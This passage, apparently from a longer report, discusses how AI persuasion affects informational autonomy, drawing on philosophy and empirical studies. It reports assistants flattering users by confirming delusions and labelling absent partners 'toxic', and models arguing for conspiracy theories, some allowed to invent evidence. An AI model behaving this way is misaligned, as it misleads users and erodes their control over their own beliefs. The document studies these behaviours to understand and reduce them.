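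To measure how persuasion spreads from person to person, researchers could give a persuasive chatbot to one person in each of several thousand households and question the other members. If the chatbot argued about a local ballot measure, they could run the experiment on whole towns and use the official results, which would also reflect how the campaigns responded.

A slant that many assistants share is harder to study, because there may be no unaffected users for comparison. Researchers can use model updates to study it. If they ask a company's model the same questions every week, they can see whether the answers change when the company replaces the model overnight. If they also survey a fixed group of the company's users, they can check whether those users' opinions shift in the same direction over the next few months while the opinions of other companies' users stay the same.

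No experiment can test the whole loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but researchers can track its parts from year to year. They could record how much AI companies spend on influencing laws and opinion, whether the laws then change in their favour, and what share of people's news comes through an AI assistant. The last measure would also show whether the conditions in which the sceptics have been right are changing.

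## What frequent persuasion could do to informational autonomy

Informational autonomy is a person's control over which information they seek and trust, and over how they form beliefs from it. Estimates of votes and sales don't show whether people have kept that control. Someone who stops reading anything an assistant hasn't summarised could lose some of it and still vote the same way. An assistant could also change many of a person's opinions without reducing their control, if it gave them good evidence and they looked at it properly.

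The idea is too broad to measure as a whole, but researchers can check four parts of it separately:

- **Choice of sources.** The person decides where information comes from and could go elsewhere. Researchers can count the independent sources someone uses before a decision.
- **Awareness of influence.** The person knows who is trying to persuade them and why. Researchers can compare what users believe about this with the truth, as Salvi and colleagues did when they asked readers which books had sponsors.
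- **Means of checking.** The person has the time, skill and access to judge what they hear. Researchers can test whether people tell true claims from false ones.
- **Revision.** The person can change their mind when better evidence arrives. Researchers can supply a correction and see what happens.

A person can have one of these without the others. Readers who saw "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment knew the chatbot was promoting certain books, but they could not easily check what it left out about the rest.

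### Why giving reasons seems to respect people

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider its damage to autonomy deeper and more insidious than the money it can cost people. On the standard view, giving reasons avoids this damage because the listener can examine and reject them.

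*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* describes two ways manipulation can bypass a person's judgement. It can work without their awareness, or it can stir up a feeling that they notice but that conflicts with what they think. Either way, the process itself does harm. Rational persuasion can still lead to a bad outcome when someone doesn't know a relevant fact, such as that a child is allergic to an ingredient in a nutritious meal.

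Real conversations often mix the two. A fitness coach might cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. The standard view can still be applied by judging each remark separately. Quantity is harder for it to account for, because giving a listener a thousand good reasons seems just as respectful as giving one.

### When good reasons can wrong the listener

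In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that rational persuasion can be wrong in itself, although other considerations may outweigh the wrong. Under their strict definition, Alice rationally persuades Bertha if she brings Bertha to adopt a view solely by giving her reasons, Bertha adopts the view because she recognises those reasons, and Alice intends all of this. A reason has to be a fact that really counts in favour of the view, so a lie can't be one.

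They then list five features that can make influence wrong. It may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone with no standing to persuade them. Three kinds of case fit the definition but still have some of these features.

A politician may tell conservative workers about his plans for jobs and mention his support for gay rights only to another audience. Everything he says is true, but each audience gets a misleading picture of him. In another case, Bertha has just learned she is pregnant and wants time to think, but Alice, who barely knows her, presses good arguments on her without being asked. In a third case, a woman knows that a shop is closed but wants someone to believe it is open, so she mentions only that it normally opens at this hour and that nobody has reported a closure.

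An assistant could fit its case to each user, volunteer arguments about a private decision, and select true facts that mislead. Experiments confirm that selecting facts works. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. The share of its relevant claims that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%, but the model still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.9 points without the restriction. A ban on false statements would therefore help a good deal but not solve the problem.

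The AI systems that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a listener needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the conversation. In practice, the listener will check a few at most and take the rest on trust.

Under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, some of this may not be rational persuasion. The definition excludes false claims. It also excludes cases where a listener is impressed by the length of the list without weighing anything on it. Researchers don't know how often this happens.

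The harder case is a persuader who makes only true claims to a listener who gives each one some thought. This meets the definition, so any objection must come from the five features. The most plausible objection is that the persuader interferes with the listener's autonomy by leaving no time to check the claims. Mitchell and Douglas note that people overloaded with evidence struggle to separate strong from weak. They cite an experiment in which seeing a petition against human-caused climate change, with the names of 31,000 supposed scientists, cancelled out the effect of learning that 97% of climate scientists accept it.

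Speed and volume can't be the whole objection, though, because a textbook also contains more claims than any student could check, and few people would say that it wrongs its readers. But other experts have reviewed the textbook, its author didn't choose each fact to persuade a particular reader, and the student can stop for a week and come back. A fast persuader lacks these protections unless someone builds them in. It would be much easier to defend if it gave its sources, marked the two or three claims its case depends on, and didn't ask for a decision in the same sitting.

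Marin (2024) argues in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* that rational persuasion becomes wrongful because of the environment in which people encounter reasons. Someone who searches for a healthier diet finds arguments for incompatible diets and can't tell which are stronger, so they may side with whoever reached them first. An AI assistant could help by sorting the evidence, but it would also be the first source they heard from on almost every subject.

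Mitchell and Douglas limit their account to persuaders who have intentions, which excludes many cases of accidental flattery. They leave open whether software can wrong anyone by itself. The four parts of informational autonomy also cover unintended persuasion, since a user who has no time to check a claim is in the same position whether or not anybody meant to persuade them.

### A week of conversations with Claude

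The largest study of these effects in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to think, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrub. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't really think they matter most. Or it might write a public comment at her request that doesn't express her view.

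A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and another rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

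| | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Misaligned actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

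The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential for distortion. By this broader count, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential to distort beliefs, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. Software development made up roughly 40% of use, but less than 1% of those conversations had such potential. If people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot at these rates, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

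Claude rarely made things up in these conversations. It most often distorted beliefs by emphatically agreeing with what users already suspected, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them. In conversations about partners, it called people it had never met "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

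Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few objected to what they got. These cases fit poorly with the standard view of manipulation, since nobody hid anything or set out to exploit a weakness. The users chose to consult Claude and knew what it was. They mainly lacked a way to check what it told them, because Claude had heard only their side and usually agreed with it.

### Rising rates and high approval

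Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Users brought more personal subjects to Claude over that time, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The new models Anthropic released in May may have contributed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have given users fewer obvious mistakes to complain about, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

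Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that users had acted or made value judgements against their own values, and those signs often included regret. People seem to penalise the harm they notice, so a company that trained a model on their ratings would teach it to avoid drafting messages that users regret, but might also teach it to confirm more false beliefs.

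Companies usually train AI models on scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and this seems to weaken the effect. The researchers had a Claude model generate 3,600 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude then answered each prompt 32 times, and the researchers selected the replies that a preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore didn't push Claude towards such replies, but it did little to prevent them.

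None of the study's figures measures how often people were harmed. A woman who sends a breakup message written by Claude may always be glad she did. The study also had no comparison group, and a friend who heard only her side might have called her partner a narcissist too. But someone who regrets following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot, and someone who still holds a false belief sees no reason for regret, so the true number of distortions could be higher than the signs suggest.

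Rare events are also hard to count. If the model that rated the conversations wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.076% reported for beliefs. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for a broad picture but not to rule out such an error rate. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they also couldn't tell whether the severe cases came from many people who each had one such conversation or from a few people who had them repeatedly.

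Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual losses could affect society. Before AI replaces people in important jobs, people who work with it will compete against people who don't. If those who use AI win, and their work reflects their values less faithfully, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want even while people still nominally do the work. This remains a hypothesis, which the conversations do not directly test.

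### Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs

Frequent contact with a persuasive AI could also leave people better informed. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and then had an AI system argue against it. The effects, 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, were unusually large compared with those of earlier attempts to correct such beliefs, and had hardly changed two months later.

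The same researchers ran two more experiments to find out which features of the conversation mattered. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports results from 2,193 Americans, whose average belief in their chosen theory started at about 80 on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
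| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, with a newer model** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that clearly reduced the effect. People mostly credited facts and logic when they explained why they had changed their minds. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it afterwards, compared with 1.5% of those who had the unrelated chat. Even an unusually effective correction therefore did not persuade most believers that their theory was probably false.

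Two of these results bear directly on autonomy. Telling people about the AI's aim didn't detectably make it less persuasive, so persuaders with good evidence may have little reason to hide what they are doing. Shorter replies didn't noticeably weaken the effect either, although they contained about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. A persuader might therefore succeed while giving its listener fewer claims to check. However, the groups were too small to settle either point. The first experiment could reliably detect only losses of more than half the effect, so the results are compatible with Orchinik and Rand's finding that warnings reduce political persuasion.

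People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, so blind deference to a machine can't explain this result. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect, but people one SD below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points.

This is less reassuring in light of experiments in which AI argued for conspiracy theories. In the first, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, which lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for one. People who heard the case for a theory thought the arguments were stronger than those who heard the case against, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Listeners who respond to evidence in good faith therefore benefit when the persuader is honest but are misled when it is dishonest, and it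 is hard to tell which is happening during the conversation.

People could still revise their beliefs, and a correction left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers gave the correction immediately and told people that the AI had misled them. An ordinary user would have to come across a correction by chance, perhaps months later, and might never connect it with the original conversation.

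Developers can do a good deal to protect listeners. Researchers told four newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote it in 88% to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead. Users' control over their beliefs thus depended heavily on a choice their model's developer made.

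Frequent use of AI might give people some protection against being persuaded by it. People who used AI more often were harder to persuade in either direction, while those who trusted it more were easier to persuade. Regular users may have learned from its mistakes, or people who are hard to persuade may find more uses for it. If years of use also build trust, the two tendencies could offset each other.

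### An assistant that asks instead of steering

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that assistants should help people think through a question without leading them to an answer chosen in advance. Koralus starts from the problem that modern life presents more decisions than people can handle. People who refuse AI's help may therefore become ineffective, but those who accept it may end up living by priorities that aren't theirs, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

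The worry extends to well-meant nudges, such as enrolling staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Employees who all get the same default can discuss it and complain. If an assistant frames every choice differently for every user, people have no common experience to complain about. They may also stop learning from their own decisions, because they never think about the options the assistant has filtered out. Koralus considers this learning essential, since a default that suits people today may not suit them after the world has changed.

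The model for the alternative is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions on a subject. Students often can't tell what the tutor thinks. Koralus calls a judgement stable, or in "erotetic equilibrium", if the person would keep it whatever reasonable questions came up. If a question helps someone reach such a judgement, the judgement is still their own, even if a machine asked the question.

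Koralus gives the example of a man ordering dinner in a hurry. He picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which he would also choose after long reflection. If the food-ordering app shows him what is most popular in his area, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, a motive he would reject if he thought about it. The app has then moved him away from a choice he would endorse on reflection, without lying to him or removing an option.

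Koralus acknowledges that questions can also manipulate people, and the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements provides some evidence of this. In that experiment, a chatbot with hidden instructions shifted people's ratings mostly by asking questions and raising considerations. Koralus responds that the assistant itself must seek the truth and that its user must control it. The proposal therefore includes strict privacy, protection against outside tampering, and a market in which people can choose among assistants and the sets of questions they use.

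That market may be the weakest part of the plan. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three assistants, more than half chose the flattering one, and Claude's users highly rated conversations in which it gave them verdicts. Being questioned is also tiring. Koralus accepts that nobody can examine everything, and that people who have arranged their lives well can often follow their first impulse. A tutor-like assistant would have to learn when not to ask questions, such as when someone just wants to buy a light bulb.

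Koralus's argument is philosophical, not experimental, but researchers could test it. They could randomly assign people facing a real decision to an assistant that recommends an option or one that asks questions. A month later, they could present everyone with the main objections to their decision and see who still stood by it, and who could explain the case for the option they had rejected.

### One assistant for news, shopping and a quarrel

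Suppose Helen, a nurse, consults the same AI assistant every day. She asks it about the news, including a plan to close her local library, and about what to buy, currently a dishwasher. For some weeks she has also been asking about a quarrel with her brother over who should look after their mother.

| Part of autonomy | What could grow stronger | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | The assistant finds the council's budget and repair records for dishwashers, which she wouldn't have looked for | It selects nearly everything she reads, and she stops visiting other sources |
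| Awareness of influence | It can tell her who funds a campaign group or a review site | She can't see its instructions, or know which web pages someone wrote to influence it |
| Means of checking | It explains the budget and links to the figures | It produces claims faster than she can check them, and knows the quarrel only from her |
| Revision | She can ask for the best case against her view at any hour | Nobody tells her when last month's answer turns out to be wrong |

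Helen probably benefits most from the assistant's help with the library plan. The documents are public, her neighbours are arguing about the same plan, and a serious mistake has a fair chance of being discovered. Ten minutes with the assistant may teach her more than she would ever have learned alone. She has less protection with the dishwasher, because she'll never own the models the assistant passed over, but a poor choice will cost her only a limited amount of money.

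The quarrel is the most worrying case. No document can settle whether her brother is selfish or exhausted. He is the best independent source on the question, and he is also the person she has stopped asking. If the average for relationships and lifestyle applied to her, one conversation a day about him would give

365 × 0.08 ≈ 29

conversations a year with at least moderate potential for distortion. But averages say little about one person. If she usually asks what he might be upset about, there may be none. If she asks every evening whether she is right, there may be hundreds.

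Using one assistant for everything also connects these risks. Good advice about dishwashers may make Helen trust what it writes about her brother, though it has far less information about him. If she asks it to check its own answer, she is still relying on the same source. Because it remembers past conversations, it might remind her that in March she was grateful for her brother's patience, or it might treat her angriest account of him as an established fact in every later conversation.

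Small changes could help protect Helen's informational autonomy. Before drafting a message to her brother, the assistant could ask her how he would describe what happened. It could also tell her when new information contradicts an earlier answer. Helen could make a habit of phoning him before she sends anything, and of reading one local newspaper herself.

A survey of attitudes would miss most of these effects. After a year, Helen might have the same opinion of the library plan, with much better reasons for it, but hardly speak to her brother. To detect such changes, researchers would have to follow people like her for months and record which sources they still use, whether they can spot an error, and whom they ask when they are unsure.
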